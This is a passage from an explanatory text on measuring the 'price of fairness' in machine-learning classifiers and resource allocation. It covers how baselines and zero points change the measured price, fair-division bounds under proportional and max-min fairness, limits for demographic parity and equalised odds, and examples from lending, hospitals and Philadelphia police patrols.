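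Heidari and colleagues start from Rawls's "veil of ignorance". The designer imagines being one of the people the model will be applied to, without knowing which one, and chooses the model that offers the best prospects. Suppose one model gives each of five people a benefit of 0.8, while another gives them 0.78, 0.9, 0.92, 1.1 and 1.3. A designer who considered only equality would choose the first model, but the second is clearly better from behind the veil, because one person loses 0.02 and the other four gain at least 0.1 each.

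To make this precise, Heidari and colleagues raise each person's benefit to a power between 0 and 1 and take the average. A lower power means more aversion to the risk of ending up badly off. They then train the most accurate model whose average is at least a set minimum. In their experiments, a higher minimum or greater risk aversion reduced accuracy further.

Here the fairness requirement is a minimum level of welfare, and the utility it reduces is accuracy. If both used the same welfare average, the price of fairness would be zero, because the model with the highest welfare would meet any minimum that some model could meet.

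Measuring only the applicants' welfare causes a different problem. Heidari and colleagues show that the classifier that maximises it gives everyone the favourable decision. In the lending example, the lender would make 2,000 loans, and the applicants' total benefit would be 2,500 on Heidari and colleagues' scale. This classifier would also satisfy all three equal-rate rules, so the price of each would be zero. The percentages in the last two columns of the table are therefore changes in welfare, not prices of fairness.

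A sensible total has to include the cost of approving loans. One option is to add the applicants' gains to the lender's profit. If each loan is worth a tenth of a unit to the person who gets it, the best total is 630 and the best under demographic parity is 600, so the price of fairness falls from 11% to 5%. Another option is to count profit and welfare separately. *Protecting the Protected Group* (2019) does this by imposing fairness rules on a deployer who maximises profit and measuring the groups' welfare on its own.

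Sometimes the relevant utility is society's, rather than that of the deployer or the person judged. For bail decisions, Corbett-Davies and colleagues counted the crimes that detention prevents and subtracted the cost of detaining people. Heidari and colleagues note that this measures the effect on society, and that a high-risk defendant would still benefit from release.

### Where zero lies

Under demographic parity the lender loses 60 units of profit and makes 60 fewer correct decisions, which is a loss of 11% in profit but only 4% in correct decisions. The percentages differ because the number of correct decisions is always 1,000 higher than the profit. A lender that refuses everyone earns nothing but makes 1,000 correct decisions, because 1,000 applicants would have defaulted. Profit is therefore measured relative to refusing everyone, and accuracy relative to getting every decision wrong.

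Plain accuracy usually makes the price of fairness look small because it measures the loss relative to a classifier that is always wrong, which nobody would deploy. Suppose a fairness rule lowers accuracy from 0.90 to 0.86, and 20% of people have a positive true label. The price is then about 4% of the original accuracy. But labeling everyone negative would already give an accuracy of 0.80, and relative to that baseline the rule cuts the model's gain from 0.10 to 0.06, a price of 40%.

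| What counts as zero | Its accuracy | Gain before | Gain after | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every decision wrong | 0 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 4.4% |
| A fair coin toss | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 10% |
| Accepting 20% at random | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 18% |
| Refusing everyone | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 40% |

The third row follows *On the relation between accuracy and fairness in binary classification* (2015), which uses a random classifier as one of its baselines. If a fraction π₀ of people have a positive label and the classifier accepts a fraction π at random, its accuracy is

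π₀π + (1 − π₀)(1 − π).

This zero point depends on the acceptance rate, which a fairness rule may change. Suppose the fair model accepts 30% of people instead of 20%. A random classifier with the same rate has an accuracy of only 0.62, so the fair model's gain over chance is 0.24, compared with 0.22 for the original model. The price of fairness then seems negative, although accuracy has fallen. To avoid this, both models need the same zero point.

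When utility is profit, making no loans is a natural zero point. For a medical model, the zero point may be the care that patients would get without the model. The choice of zero point can also change which outcome is proportionally fair. Suppose the hospital's doctors alone would diagnose 40% of the majority and 20% of the minority correctly. If utility is the improvement over the doctors, the proportionally fair choice is to use model X for three quarters of patients instead of half, because each group then improves by 30 percentage points. Even if the fair choice stays the same, the zero point affects the percentage of utility lost, but not the additive price, which is the best total minus the fair total.

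### The baseline

The price of fairness can't be negative when it is measured against the best available total, because the fair choice is one of the available options. But published comparisons often use another baseline. The lender earns 500 units under demographic parity, and the measured price depends on which baseline that is compared with.

| Baseline | Profit | Measured price |
|---|---|---|
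| Perfect knowledge of who will repay | 1,000 | 50% |
| Best rule that uses the score | 560 | 11% |
| Simple scorecard that misses 50 of the 200 good prospects in B | 520 | 4% |
| Current rule, which lends to nobody in B | 400 | −25% |

Perfect knowledge is the wrong baseline because comparing with it counts the lender's ignorance as a cost of fairness. Even with no fairness rule, the lender earns 44% less than it would with perfect knowledge. Comparing with the current rule instead makes fairness look too profitable. Demographic parity appears to raise profit by 25%, but the gain comes from lending to good prospects in B, which the lender could have done without any fairness rule. In general, the measured price is negative whenever the baseline's total utility is lower than the fair model's.

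*Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) contains a real example. It is about models that learn from many tables of data and can then make predictions for new ones. One fair version was 5.3% less accurate than the strongest ordinary model of this type and 2% less accurate than XGB, a standard method based on decision trees. But it was 0.1% more accurate than logistic regression, a simpler method.

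Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, trained about 11,000 models, mostly on American census data, and found that some fairness methods beat the unconstrained models on test accuracy. This may be because some of those methods used far more computing power. To compare models on equal terms, Cruz and Hardt devised "unprocessing". They keep the scores a fair model gives people, drop the fairness requirement and choose the threshold for each group that maximises accuracy. The result shows how accurate the same scores could have been without the requirement.

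But unprocessing a single model can understate the price of fairness, because the fairness method may have made the model's scores worse. Suppose a fair model has an accuracy of 0.84, its unprocessed version reaches 0.85 and another model trained on the same data reaches 0.88. The price is 1.2% against the unprocessed version but 4.5% against the best model. To avoid this, Cruz and Hardt unprocess all the models and use the most accurate one as their reference.

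A comparison with the current model is still useful to someone deciding whether to replace it. It also matters in American discrimination law, where a firm may have to look for a "less discriminatory algorithm". *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) describes a proposal under which such a model must perform as well as one that is already good enough to deploy. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that a firm can almost certainly find a less discriminatory model with some effort, because equally accurate models often make different decisions about individuals. If so, the firm can reduce discrimination without losing performance relative to its current model, but the price of fairness relative to the best possible model may still be positive.

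Collecting more data can also hide the price of fairness. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026), a paper on property tax assessments, cites research in which more data improved both fairness and accuracy. But the new data also improve the best result possible without a fairness constraint. If they raise the lender's best profit from 560 to 600 and its profit under the constraint to 570, the lender is better off than before, but fairness still costs 5% of the best profit. If the recorded labels are biased, accuracy is a doubtful measure of either model, as *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* (2019) argues.

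The fair total also depends on which rules are permitted. Equalised odds costs the lender 43% if it may treat people with the same score differently by group. Under a shared model, it can satisfy equalised odds only by giving all 2,000 applicants the same chance of a loan, which earns nothing and makes the price 100%.

### Comparing different people's utilities

Adding up utilities assumes that one person's gain can offset another's loss. Fair division traditionally avoids comparing utilities between people because they may be on different scales. Proportional fairness selects the same outcome whatever units each person's utility is measured in, but calculating its price still requires these comparisons.

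Hossain and colleagues reply that the outcomes of classification often do share a scale, such as money or the chance of getting the preferred decision. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* makes a similar distinction. One may rescale utilities so that all the maxima are equal if they only express each player's preferences among the options, but rescaling discards real differences if they measure life-years, hours of delay or money. For example, if the best model for one group finds 90% of cancers and the best for another finds 60%, dividing each group's rate by its maximum gives both models a perfect score of 1.

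A common unit lets us add up people's utilities, but a loan can still be worth more to one person than to another. One could ask people how much a correct decision is worth to them. *Welfare-Optimal Classification with Accuracy Auctions* (2026) maximises the average of these values, but uses an auction because people have a reason to exaggerate them. Hu and Chen think a government can justifiably compare people's utilities in lending, because it has a strong interest in how credit is distributed.

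A price measured in the lender's profit avoids such a comparison only because it leaves out the applicants' interests. Where no common scale is defensible, it's better to report each group's change separately. In the hospital, moving from model X to the even mixture lowers the majority's rate of correct diagnosis by 20 percentage points and raises the minority's by 20.

### What a stated price must specify

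The lender's price of 11% is meaningful only together with these details:

- Players and weights: two groups of 1,000 applicants, with every applicant counting equally.
- Utility: the lender's profit, at one unit gained per repaid loan and one lost per default.
- Zero point: making no loans.
- Baseline: the most profitable rule that uses the same scores, with a separate threshold for each group if the lender wants one.
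- Fairness rule: exactly equal approval rates, with a lottery among applicants who have the same score.
- Population: 2,000 hypothetical applicants.

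## Testing whether a fair-division bound covers a classifier

An analyst who has chosen the groups, their utilities and the zero point can check whether a bound from fair division limits the price of fairness for a particular classifier. Bertsimas and colleagues proved bounds that hold only if the utility set is convex and compact, no group's utility is negative, and the fairness rule is either proportional fairness or max-min fairness. The formula must also fit the groups' maximum utilities. If any of these conditions fails, the price can be several times the bound.

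### Choosing between models at random

Whether a classifier's utility set is convex usually depends on whether the decision-maker may toss a weighted coin between models.

Suppose a hospital has three models for finding tumours. Model X finds 80% of the tumours in group A and 10% of those in group B. Model Y finds 10% in A and 80% in B, and model Z finds 30% in both. If the hospital must use a single model, max-min fairness selects Z, because Z finds 30% of the tumours in the worse-served group, while X and Y find 10%. Proportional fairness also selects Z, because the product of its two rates is larger (0.3 × 0.3 is more than 0.8 × 0.1). The sum of the two rates falls from 0.9 with X or Y to 0.6 with Z, a loss of 33%. When two groups have the same maximum rate, as here, the bounds on this loss are 6.7% for proportional fairness and 11% for max-min fairness, so neither bound holds.

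If the hospital may instead toss a fair coin between X and Y for each patient, each group can expect 45% of its tumours to be found. The total stays at 0.9, so fairness does not reduce it. With 1,000 tumours in each group, the share found in each will almost certainly be within five percentage points of 45%. A single toss for the whole hospital would produce the same expected utilities but leave one group with a model that finds only 10% of its tumours.

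Randomisation can matter even more under other fairness rules. *Envy-Free Classification* (Balcan and Noothigattu, 2018) shows that the best deterministic envy-free classifier can have arbitrarily many times the loss of the best randomised one. A deterministic classifier with a very low loss can't be used alone if it leaves people envious, but a lottery can combine it with another classifier that gives those people far more than they need to be free of envy.

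The utility of a fair coin toss between two rules must also equal the average of their utilities. This holds for accuracy, profit and the share of tumours found, but not for precision, the share of approved applicants who repay. Suppose one rule approves 100 applicants, of whom 90 repay, and another approves 900, of whom 450 repay, so their precision is 90% and 50%. If a fair coin toss picks the rule for each applicant, the combined rule approves 500 people on average, of whom 270 repay. Its precision is about 54%, not the 70% average of the two rules. A utility set measured in precision therefore need not be convex, even if lotteries are allowed.

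Compactness is rarely an obstacle. With a finite list of models, the set of all mixtures is closed and bounded. With an infinite family, accuracy still lies between 0 and 1, and adding any missing limit points changes the best total by at most an arbitrarily small amount.

The fair model can be hard to find even when the utility set is convex. The bound applies to the best model that meets the fairness rule, but training may stop at a worse one. *Fair for All* (Krishnaswamy, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) allows randomised classifiers, yet requiring each group's error to be close to the lowest achievable for that group still leads to a non-convex optimisation problem.

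### Utilities below zero

Accuracy is never negative, but a lender's profit from a group can be. Suppose a lender must apply the same rule to two groups, A and B. Rule X earns 1 unit from A and loses 0.1 on B. Rule Y loses 5 units on A and earns 1 from B. The lender can also refuse everyone, or choose at random among the three options.

The best total is 0.9, from rule X. Max-min fairness uses X about 85% of the time and Y otherwise, which earns 0.07 from each group and loses 84% of the best total. Proportional fairness uses X slightly more often and loses 70%. Both groups have a maximum of 1, so the theorem would limit these losses to 11% and 6.7%, but it doesn't apply here. Its proof compares the fair point only with points at which every group has at least zero, and rule X puts one group below zero. The price of fairness can come arbitrarily close to 100% if the losses are so large that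 hardly any mixture is profitable for both groups.

A lender that may refuse a whole group avoids this problem, because it would combine rule X for A with refusing everyone in B. No group would then have a negative utility when the total is highest. Adding a constant to every group's utility can also make the numbers positive, but it moves the zero point. The theorem then limits the loss as a share of the new, larger total, which is of little use for estimating the share of profit lost. In the lending model of Jabbari and Wang, where the worst-case price approaches 100%, some applicants also have a negative expected utility for the lender.

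### Different maxima and different versions of max-min fairness

Groups' maximum utilities often differ because some groups are harder to predict. If the best model for group A is 95% accurate and the best for group B is 80% accurate, the limits that assume equal maximum utilities don't apply. The formulas in *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* then allow a loss of up to 10.5% under proportional fairness and 13.9% under max-min fairness.

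For max-min fairness, these formulas assume that each group's utility is divided by its maximum. With two groups, the rule then gives both the largest possible equal fraction of their maxima. Economists call this the Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining solution. Machine-learning researchers more often maximise the raw accuracy of the worst-served group. The two versions agree when the maxima are equal, but can otherwise differ widely.

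Suppose a company can use a model that is 95% accurate for group A and 54% accurate for group B, a model that is 55% accurate for both, or any random mixture of the two.

| Choice | Accuracy in A | Accuracy in B | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | 95% | 54% | 0% |
| Max-min fairness after dividing by each maximum | 93.3% | 54.04% | 1.1% |
| Max-min fairness on raw accuracy | 55% | 55% | 26% |

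The tight limit for maxima of 95% and 55% is 21.5%. The raw version exceeds it because it gives up 40 percentage points in A to gain one in B. After division by the maxima, B already has 98% of its maximum under the first model, so there is little left to correct.

Krishnaswamy and colleagues also argue for judging a model against the best classifier for each group. They point out that under an absolute standard, a group that is inherently harder to classify can hold back performance on the others.

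### When each group has its own rule

If a decision-maker can use a separate rule for each group and nothing is scarce, improving one group's outcome doesn't worsen another's. If the maximum accuracy is 95% for group A and 80% for group B, any accuracy up to 95% for A can be combined with any accuracy up to 80% for B. The utility set is then a rectangle, or a box if there are more groups, and its top corner gives every group its maximum. That corner maximizes the total, the product and the worst-off group's utility, so the price of fairness is zero under both proportional and max-min fairness. Dividing the utilities by their maxima doesn't change this.

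Elmachtoub, Kim and Tan (2026), in *Learning Fair Demand Models*, noted the same effect in a pricing model. A seller estimates how strongly demand falls as price rises in each of two customer groups, using a separate parameter for each group. Minimising the larger of the two prediction errors changes nothing, because ordinary training already minimises each error separately. Elmachtoub and his colleagues therefore call this form of fairness "vacuous" in their model.

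Requiring equal errors does raise the total error when demand is noisier in one group. No amount of data will make that group's predictions as good as the other's, so the seller can only equalise the errors by making the better predictions worse. In one of their numerical examples, the noise leaves mean squared errors of 0.01 and 0.25. Full equality would raise the first error to 0.25 and the total from 0.26 to 0.50, an increase of 92%.

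The seller can make the better estimate less accurate in two ways. It can overestimate customers' price sensitivity, which leads to a lower price and benefits those customers, or underestimate it, which leads to a higher price. Both options reduce profit and satisfy the fairness rule with the same total error, so the training software may return either. Elmachtoub and colleagues proved that if the software picks one at random, tightening the rule at first reduces both expected consumer benefit and expected social welfare.

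The rectangle with maxima of 95% and 80% shows the same contrast. Max-min fairness leaves both groups at their maxima, for a total of 1.75. Equal accuracy lowers group A to 80% and the total to 1.60. The price of fairness is therefore 8.6% for equal accuracy and zero for max-min fairness, although both might seem to reflect concern for the worse-served group.

The lender with separate thresholds for two groups of 1,000 applicants is also in this position. It can earn at most 400 units from A and 160 from B, and it can reach both maxima at once. If each group's utility is the profit earned from it, neither proportional nor max-min fairness reduces total profit. The tight limit for maxima of 400 and 160 is 30% under both rules, so the theorem holds here, but its limit is far above the actual price of fairness, which is zero.

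Separate rules are not enough if the groups compete for a fixed number of places, as in Bachmat and Livni Navon's model, because giving one group more places can leave fewer for another.

### When all groups share one model

A shared model makes groups compete even when nothing is scarce, because the same features may require different decisions in different groups. Suppose a hospital must use one model for groups A and B, which count equally. In A, a high level of a blood marker means a patient has a disease, and a low level means they don't. For 60% of patients in B, the marker means the opposite, and the model can't distinguish these patients from those in A. The other 40% of B have a distinctive test result, so the model can always diagnose them correctly.

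If the model reads the marker in the way that suits A with probability p, its accuracy is p in A and 0.4 + 0.6(1 − p) in B. These are the same as the utilities of the physicists and biologists who share a computing cluster, if p is the physicists' share of the day hours. The best total is therefore again 1.4, and the price is 4.8% under proportional fairness and 10.7% under max-min fairness.

The theorem applies in full here because the hospital can randomise, accuracy is never negative, and each group's maximum accuracy is 1. Even without knowing how many patients are in dispute, the hospital would know that proportional fairness would reduce the groups' combined accuracy by no more than 6.7%, and max-min fairness by no more than 11%.

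These percentages exclude the loss from sharing a model. With a separate model for each group, the hospital would diagnose everyone correctly, and the total would be 2. Sharing a model reduces that total by 30% before any fairness rule applies.

Sharing a model fairly can also leave average accuracy unchanged. Krishnaswamy and colleagues describe an employer who assigns candidates to one of two jobs using two traits. One trait shows which job suits candidates of one gender, and the other trait does the same for the other gender, but the employer doesn't know anyone's gender. A model that uses only one trait is right about everyone of one gender and half of the other. Choosing between the two models with a fair coin toss gives both genders an accuracy of 75%. The average accuracy is 75% with or without the coin toss, so the price of fairness is zero.

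Krishnaswamy and colleagues' method doesn't need to know the groups, because it treats each person in the data as a player and maximises the product of everyone's chances of a correct decision. This gives every possible subgroup some protection. If some available model would classify a subgroup perfectly, the proportionally fair classifier's accuracy on that subgroup is at least the subgroup's share of the data. A subgroup that makes up a fifth of the data is therefore guaranteed only 20% accuracy, which is worse than a coin toss. But the researchers proved that, in the worst case, no randomised classifier can guarantee higher accuracy for all such subgroups at once.

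### Why equal-rate rules are different

The theorem does not cover demographic parity, equal opportunity or equalised odds, even if the utility set meets every condition. The proof needs a supporting hyperplane at the fair point, which exists only if that point is on the boundary of the utility set. Proportional and max-min fairness always choose a boundary point, because they choose a point where no group can gain without another losing. An equal-rate rule can require a point in the interior, where every group could do better at once.

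The lender's figures confirm this, since its price of fairness under equalised odds is 43%, above the 30% limit for maxima of 400 and 160. Krishnaswamy and colleagues give a simpler example, with two groups and two available classifiers. Both classifiers are equally accurate for the group that is harder to classify, but one is much better for the other group, and equalised odds selects the worse one.

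An equal-rate rule can also leave accuracy unchanged. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018) points out that a perfect classifier always satisfies equalised odds, though not demographic parity if the label is correlated with the group. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) notes that a perfect classifier also satisfies accuracy parity, which requires equal error rates across groups.

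#### Equal rates as envy-freeness and equitability

Fair-division terms also apply to equal-rate rules. Hossain and colleagues call a classifier group envy-free if the members of each group, on average, value their own outcomes at least as highly as the other group's. They proved that the three common equal-rate rules are special cases of both group envy-freeness and group equitability, which requires the groups to have equal average utility.

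If everyone gets a utility of 1 for a loan and 0 for a refusal, group equitability is the same as demographic parity. Group A doesn't envy group B if A's approval rate is at least as high as B's, so if neither group envies the other, their rates must be equal, which is also demographic parity. Applying the same definitions only to people who would repay produces equal opportunity. Applying them separately to people who would repay and people who would default produces equalised odds.

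The bounds on envy-freeness and equitability in fair division don't necessarily apply to a classifier, because they assume that whatever one player receives is unavailable to the others. Balcan and Noothigattu point out that classification outcomes are not exclusive in this way, since showing an advertisement to one person doesn't prevent anyone else from seeing it.

Hossain and colleagues therefore worked out separately how much their rules can increase a classifier's loss. Their example for group envy-freeness can be described using two ads and two groups of equal size. People in group A want to see ad 1, and people in group B want to see ad 2. The advertiser loses one unit for each person who sees the ad they want and nothing for each person who sees the other ad. Without a fairness rule, the advertiser shows everyone the ad they don't want and loses nothing.

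Let p be the share of A that sees ad 1 and q the share of B that sees ad 2. The remaining 1 − q of B sees ad 1, so A is free of envy only if p is at least 1 − q, which means p + q is at least 1. With n people in all, the advertiser's loss is (n/2)(p + q), so the loss is at least n/2.

In the example for group equitability, the advertiser instead loses one unit whenever anybody sees ad 1. Without a fairness rule, it shows everyone ad 2, which only B likes. Equal average utility requires p = q, so the loss, (n/2)(p + 1 − q), is again n/2.

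If each person's utility is 1 minus their loss, total utility falls from n to n/2 in both examples, so the price of fairness is 50%. Hossain and colleagues state only that the extra loss can grow in proportion to n, which is the fastest it can grow when each person's loss is at most 1.

They also proved that ignoring fairness can be as bad for the groups as fairness can be for the decision-maker. With ten groups, five of which want one outcome and five the other, minimising the loss can produce the largest possible gap in average utility within 25 of the 45 pairs of groups. In simulations with five ads and four groups, their training method cut the total envy between groups by roughly half or more, but had a higher loss than unconstrained training. Because some envy remained, this extra loss is not the price of exact group envy-freeness.

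#### Envy between individuals

Envy-freeness between individuals is stricter, and its price of fairness is very high when everyone wants the same loan. But Balcan and Noothigattu consider problems in which tastes differ, such as advertising or credit cards with different rewards. Giving everyone their favourite outcome is then envy-free, and the price of fairness is zero if those outcomes also earn the decision-maker the most.

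Balcan and Noothigattu prefer the individual version because a rule about group averages can permit outcomes that are plainly unfair to particular people. Under the individual version, however, a classifier may be envy-free for the people in its training data but not for new ones. They proved that if the classifier may take any form, ensuring even approximate envy-freeness among new people can require a sample that grows exponentially with the number of features. A much smaller sample is enough for mixtures of models from a sufficiently simple family.

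### At most half of the accuracy

The price of fairness under equal-rate rules is limited when utility is the accuracy of a yes-or-no decision. A classifier that accepts everyone has an acceptance rate of 100% in every group, whatever people's true labels, so it satisfies demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalised odds. A classifier that refuses everyone also satisfies all three.

A classifier that accepts everyone is right about exactly the people whom a classifier that refuses everyone gets wrong, so the accuracies of these two constant classifiers add up to 100%. The more accurate one is therefore right at least half the time. The best fair classifier is at least as accurate as that, and no classifier is more than 100% accurate, so the price of fairness can't exceed 50%.

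If the fraction of people with a positive label is π and the best possible accuracy is a, the same argument gives a lower limit:

price ≤ 1 − max(π, 1 − π)/a.

For example, if 20% of labels are positive and the best accuracy is 90%, an equal-rate rule can reduce accuracy by at most 11% of its value. With 50% positive labels, the limit is 44%. In both cases, the rule may still eliminate the entire gain in accuracy over the better constant classifier.

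The limit doesn't depend on the number of groups, whether they overlap, whether they share a model, or whether lotteries are used. It also holds when several equal-rate rules apply at once, or when a rule permits small gaps, because the constant classifiers meet all such requirements. The limit is still 50% if some correct decisions matter more than others, such as finding a cancer rather than clearing a healthy patient. The two constant classifiers' utilities then add up to that of a perfect classifier, so the better one has at least half. With more than two labels, the most common of d labels is right for at least 1/d of people, so the limit rises to 1 − 1/d, or 90% with ten labels.

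Accuracy parity needs a slightly different argument, because accepting everyone is more accurate in a group with a higher base rate. But a fair coin toss is right half the time in every group, so the price of fairness for accuracy parity is also at most 50% if the classifier may randomise.

#### Losing exactly half

Demographic parity can reduce a classifier's accuracy by the full 50%. Suppose all 500 people in group A have a positive label and all 500 in group B have a negative one. A classifier that accepts everyone in A and rejects everyone in B is right about all 1,000. Under demographic parity, both groups must have the same acceptance rate q. The classifier is then right about 500q people in A and 500(1 − q) in B, which adds up to 500, or half of the total, whatever q is.

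*Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019) proves that, under demographic parity, the error rates of two groups must add up to at least the difference between their base rates. It uses the same case to show that this bound is tight. With base rates of 1 and 0, the sum must be at least 1, and a constant classifier attains this.

Under equalised odds, the price of fairness is zero in this example, because A has no negatives and B has no positives. But it can approach 50% when a model's features carry no information about the labels in a small group. Suppose the model predicts every label correctly for the 990 people in group A, but has only uninformative features for the ten in group B. Half of each group has a positive label. Without a fairness rule, the model classifies 990 people correctly in A and, on average, five in B. Any rule accepts positives and negatives in B at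 the same rate, apart from chance. Equalised odds requires the same in A, which makes the predictions there uninformative too. The expected number of correct decisions falls from 995 to 500, a price of fairness of 49.7%, with no improvement in accuracy for B.

#### Losing all of the profit

The 50% limit doesn't apply to profit. A lender serving the same two groups, with base rates of 1 and 0, might earn one unit for each accepted person with a positive label and lose one for each accepted person with a negative label. Accepting everyone in A and no one in B would earn it 500 units. Under demographic parity, it would accept the same fraction q of each group, earning 500q from A and losing 500q on B. Its profit would be zero at any acceptance rate, so the price of fairness would be 100%.

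The decisions are the same as before, and only the zero point has moved.

#### A limit for many groups

The coin toss also improves the bounds on proportional and max-min fairness for a shared model with many groups, if each group's accuracy counts equally. It gives every group an accuracy of 1/2, which is at least half that group's maximum. Max-min fairness therefore leaves every group with at least half its maximum, so the total can't fall by more than 50%.

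For proportional fairness, let f₁, …, fₙ be the groups' accuracies at the fair point. No move from there can bring a positive sum of percentage gains, and this includes a move to the coin toss. Therefore

1/(2f₁) + … + 1/(2fₙ) ≤ n.

This means the harmonic mean of the accuracies is at least 1/2. The ordinary mean is never lower than the harmonic mean, so the total is at least n/2, and the best total is at most n.

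When the maxima are equal, this 50% limit is lower than the fair-division bound for max-min fairness with six or more groups, and for proportional fairness with 13 or more. The 50% limit also applies to max-min fairness on raw accuracy, where the fair-division bound fails if the maxima differ.

### Which limit to use

In the table, a shared model may randomise unless otherwise noted in the row, and accuracy is the share of yes-or-no decisions that are correct, with every group weighted equally.

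| Setting | Does the fair-division bound hold? | Upper limit on the price |
|---|---|---|
| Separate rule for each group, nothing scarce, proportional or max-min fairness | Yes, but it isn't needed | 0% |
| Shared model, two groups with equal maxima, proportional fairness | Yes | 6.7% |
| Shared model, two groups with equal maxima, max-min fairness | Yes | 11% |
| Shared model, n groups with unequal maxima, proportional fairness or max-min fairness after dividing by the maxima | Yes, in the version for unequal maxima | Given by the tight formula, never above 1 − 1/n; also 50% for accuracy |
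| Shared model, unequal maxima, max-min fairness on raw accuracy | No | 50% |
| Shared model without lotteries, proportional or max-min fairness | No | No general limit below 100% |
| Shared model, some group's utility can be negative, proportional or max-min fairness | No | No general limit below 100% |
| Demographic parity, equal opportunity or equalised odds, measured in accuracy | No | 50%, or less if one label is rare |
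| Demographic parity, equal opportunity or equalised odds, measured in net profit | No | No general limit below 100% |

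## Systems that share out a fixed supply

If a clinic has 100 places and more than 100 patients who need one, giving a place to one patient means refusing it to another. The same is true when a model decides which restaurants an inspector visits, who gets a job interview or a kidney, or whose request a busy server processes next. These are fair-division problems in the original sense, because the groups compete for the same limited supply. Unlike a lender with unlimited funds, a clinic can't give every group its maximum at once, however accurate its model is.

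Suppose treatment succeeds for 90% of patients in group A and 60% of patients in group B, and at least 100 patients in each group need a place. Each group's utility is its number of successful treatments, so the maximum utility is 90 for group A and 60 for group B.

| Rule | Places for A | Places for B | Successes | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | 100 | 0 | 90 | 0% |
| Proportional fairness | 50 | 50 | 45 + 30 = 75 | 16.7% |
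| Equal raw utility | 40 | 60 | 36 + 36 = 72 | 20% |

Both prices are well above the two-player limits for equal maxima, which are 6.7% for proportional fairness and 11% for max-min fairness. With maxima of 90 and 60, the tight formulas give limits of 16.8% and 18.4%, so the clinic's loss under proportional fairness is almost the largest possible. Equal raw utility, which max-min fairness on raw utilities also requires here, loses more than 18.4%. That limit applies only to max-min fairness on utilities divided by their maxima, which splits the places equally and loses 16.7%.

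Each place that goes to B instead of A yields 0.6 of a success instead of 0.9, which is a third less. The price is therefore

share of places given to B × (1 − 0.6/0.9).

A rule that gives every patient in need the same chance of a place would divide the places in proportion to need. If a tenth of these patients are in B, the price of fairness is only 3.3%. The price of an equal split also falls if A can't use every place. If only 70 patients in A need one, the best total is 63 + 18 = 81 successes. An equal split still produces 75, so its price of fairness is 7.4%.

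### Police patrols in Philadelphia

In *Fair Algorithms for Learning in Allocation Problems*, Elzayn, Jabbari and colleagues (2018) studied the rule that everyone in need of a resource should have an equal chance of receiving it. They call the people or events the resource is meant to reach "candidates". In their main example, the resource is police officers and the candidates are crimes, so fairness means that a crime is equally likely to be discovered in every district.

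The price of fairness depends on how well officers find crimes. If they stop people at random, giving offenders in every district an equal chance of being caught requires assigning officers in proportion to population, while finding the most crimes requires sending all of them to the district with the most crime per person. Elzayn and colleagues proved that the worst-case ratio of the highest number of crimes found to the number found under equal chances is the total population divided by that district's population. With ten districts of equal size, the loss can therefore approach 90%, because nine tenths of the officers may go to districts with almost no crime.

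At the other extreme, each officer discovers one crime as long as any remain in the district. For this case, Elzayn and colleagues calculated the price of fairness from crimes reported to the Philadelphia police between 2006 and 2016. The 21 districts together had about 564 reports a day, with an average of 43.5 in District 15 and 11.35 in District 1. With 50 officers, fairness did not reduce the number of crimes discovered if the chance of discovery could differ by ten percentage points between districts. With 400 officers, an allowed difference of four points was enough.

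The result for 50 officers is weaker than it looks, because they can discover at most 9% of 564 crimes. A tolerance of ten points therefore allows some districts to have no discoveries. The result for 400 officers is stronger, because they can discover up to 71%. Below these tolerances, the price of fairness could rise sharply, partly because officers can only be assigned in whole numbers. Meeting a strict tolerance sometimes meant levelling down by leaving officers unassigned.

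These estimates of the price of fairness come from simulations. No police force used the allocations, the data contain only reported crimes, and real officers don't find a crime every time. The fairness rule also doesn't account for innocent people whom the police stop.

A deployed system would also have to learn demand from its own results. If ten officers discover ten crimes, there were at least ten, but there may have been more. Elzayn and colleagues proved that, without assumptions about demand, any algorithm that guarantees fairness must at some point send a vast number of officers to each district in turn. If daily crime counts follow a Poisson distribution, as they roughly did in Philadelphia, an algorithm can avoid this by always using the best fair allocation for its current estimates.

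### Uncertain demand

Planners often have to place resources before they know who will need them. *Fairness and Utilization in Allocating Resources with Uncertain Demand* (Donahue and Kleinberg, 2019) gives an example in which storms cut the power to two houses in village A in 40% of weeks and to three houses in village B in 70% of weeks. The region has two generators, which can each supply one house and can't be moved after a storm.

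Putting both generators in B supplies 1.4 houses a week on average. Putting one in each village supplies 1.1, a loss of 21%, and the chances are still unequal, since a house without power gets a generator half the time in A and a third of the time in B. A lottery that puts one generator in each village in 80% of weeks, and both in B in the rest, gives every house without power a 40% chance of getting one. It supplies 1.16 houses a week on average, which reduces the loss to 17%.

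Donahue and Kleinberg proved that this loss can come arbitrarily close to 100% if resources come in whole units and lotteries are not allowed, even when the rule tolerates some difference in chances. They also proved that if the resource is divisible or a lottery is allowed, and chances may differ by up to α, the loss is at most 1 − α. To prove this second result, they start from the allocation with the highest total and cut the supply of every group whose candidates have a chance above α until the chance equals α. All chances then lie between 0 and α, so no two differ by more than α, and each group keeps at least a fraction α of its utility. The planner can hand out the leftover supply without breaking the rule or lowering the total.

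This is a weak guarantee, since a tolerance of ten points still permits a loss of 90%. If chances must be exactly equal, the loss can get arbitrarily close to 100%, even with a divisible resource. Suppose all 99 people in a town need a drug at once in half of all weeks, while all 9,801 people in a city need it at once in about one week in 200. If the town gets all 99 weekly doses, patients use 49.5 a week on average. Equal chances require sending 98 doses to the city, where they almost always go unused, so average use falls to about one dose a week, a loss of 98%.

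The price of fairness is zero for some common patterns of demand. An extra unit is useful to a group only if demand exceeds the group's current supply, so total use is highest when every group has the same probability of a shortage. If the groups' demand distributions are scaled copies of one another, this allocation gives each group a supply proportional to its average demand, and everyone in need has the same chance of receiving a unit. Donahue and Kleinberg showed that this holds for exponential distributions, and for the more flexible Weibull distributions when all groups have the same shape parameter.

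For power-law demand, where extremely high demand is rare but not negligible, they proved that with h groups the ratio of the best total to the fair total is at most

h × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/h).

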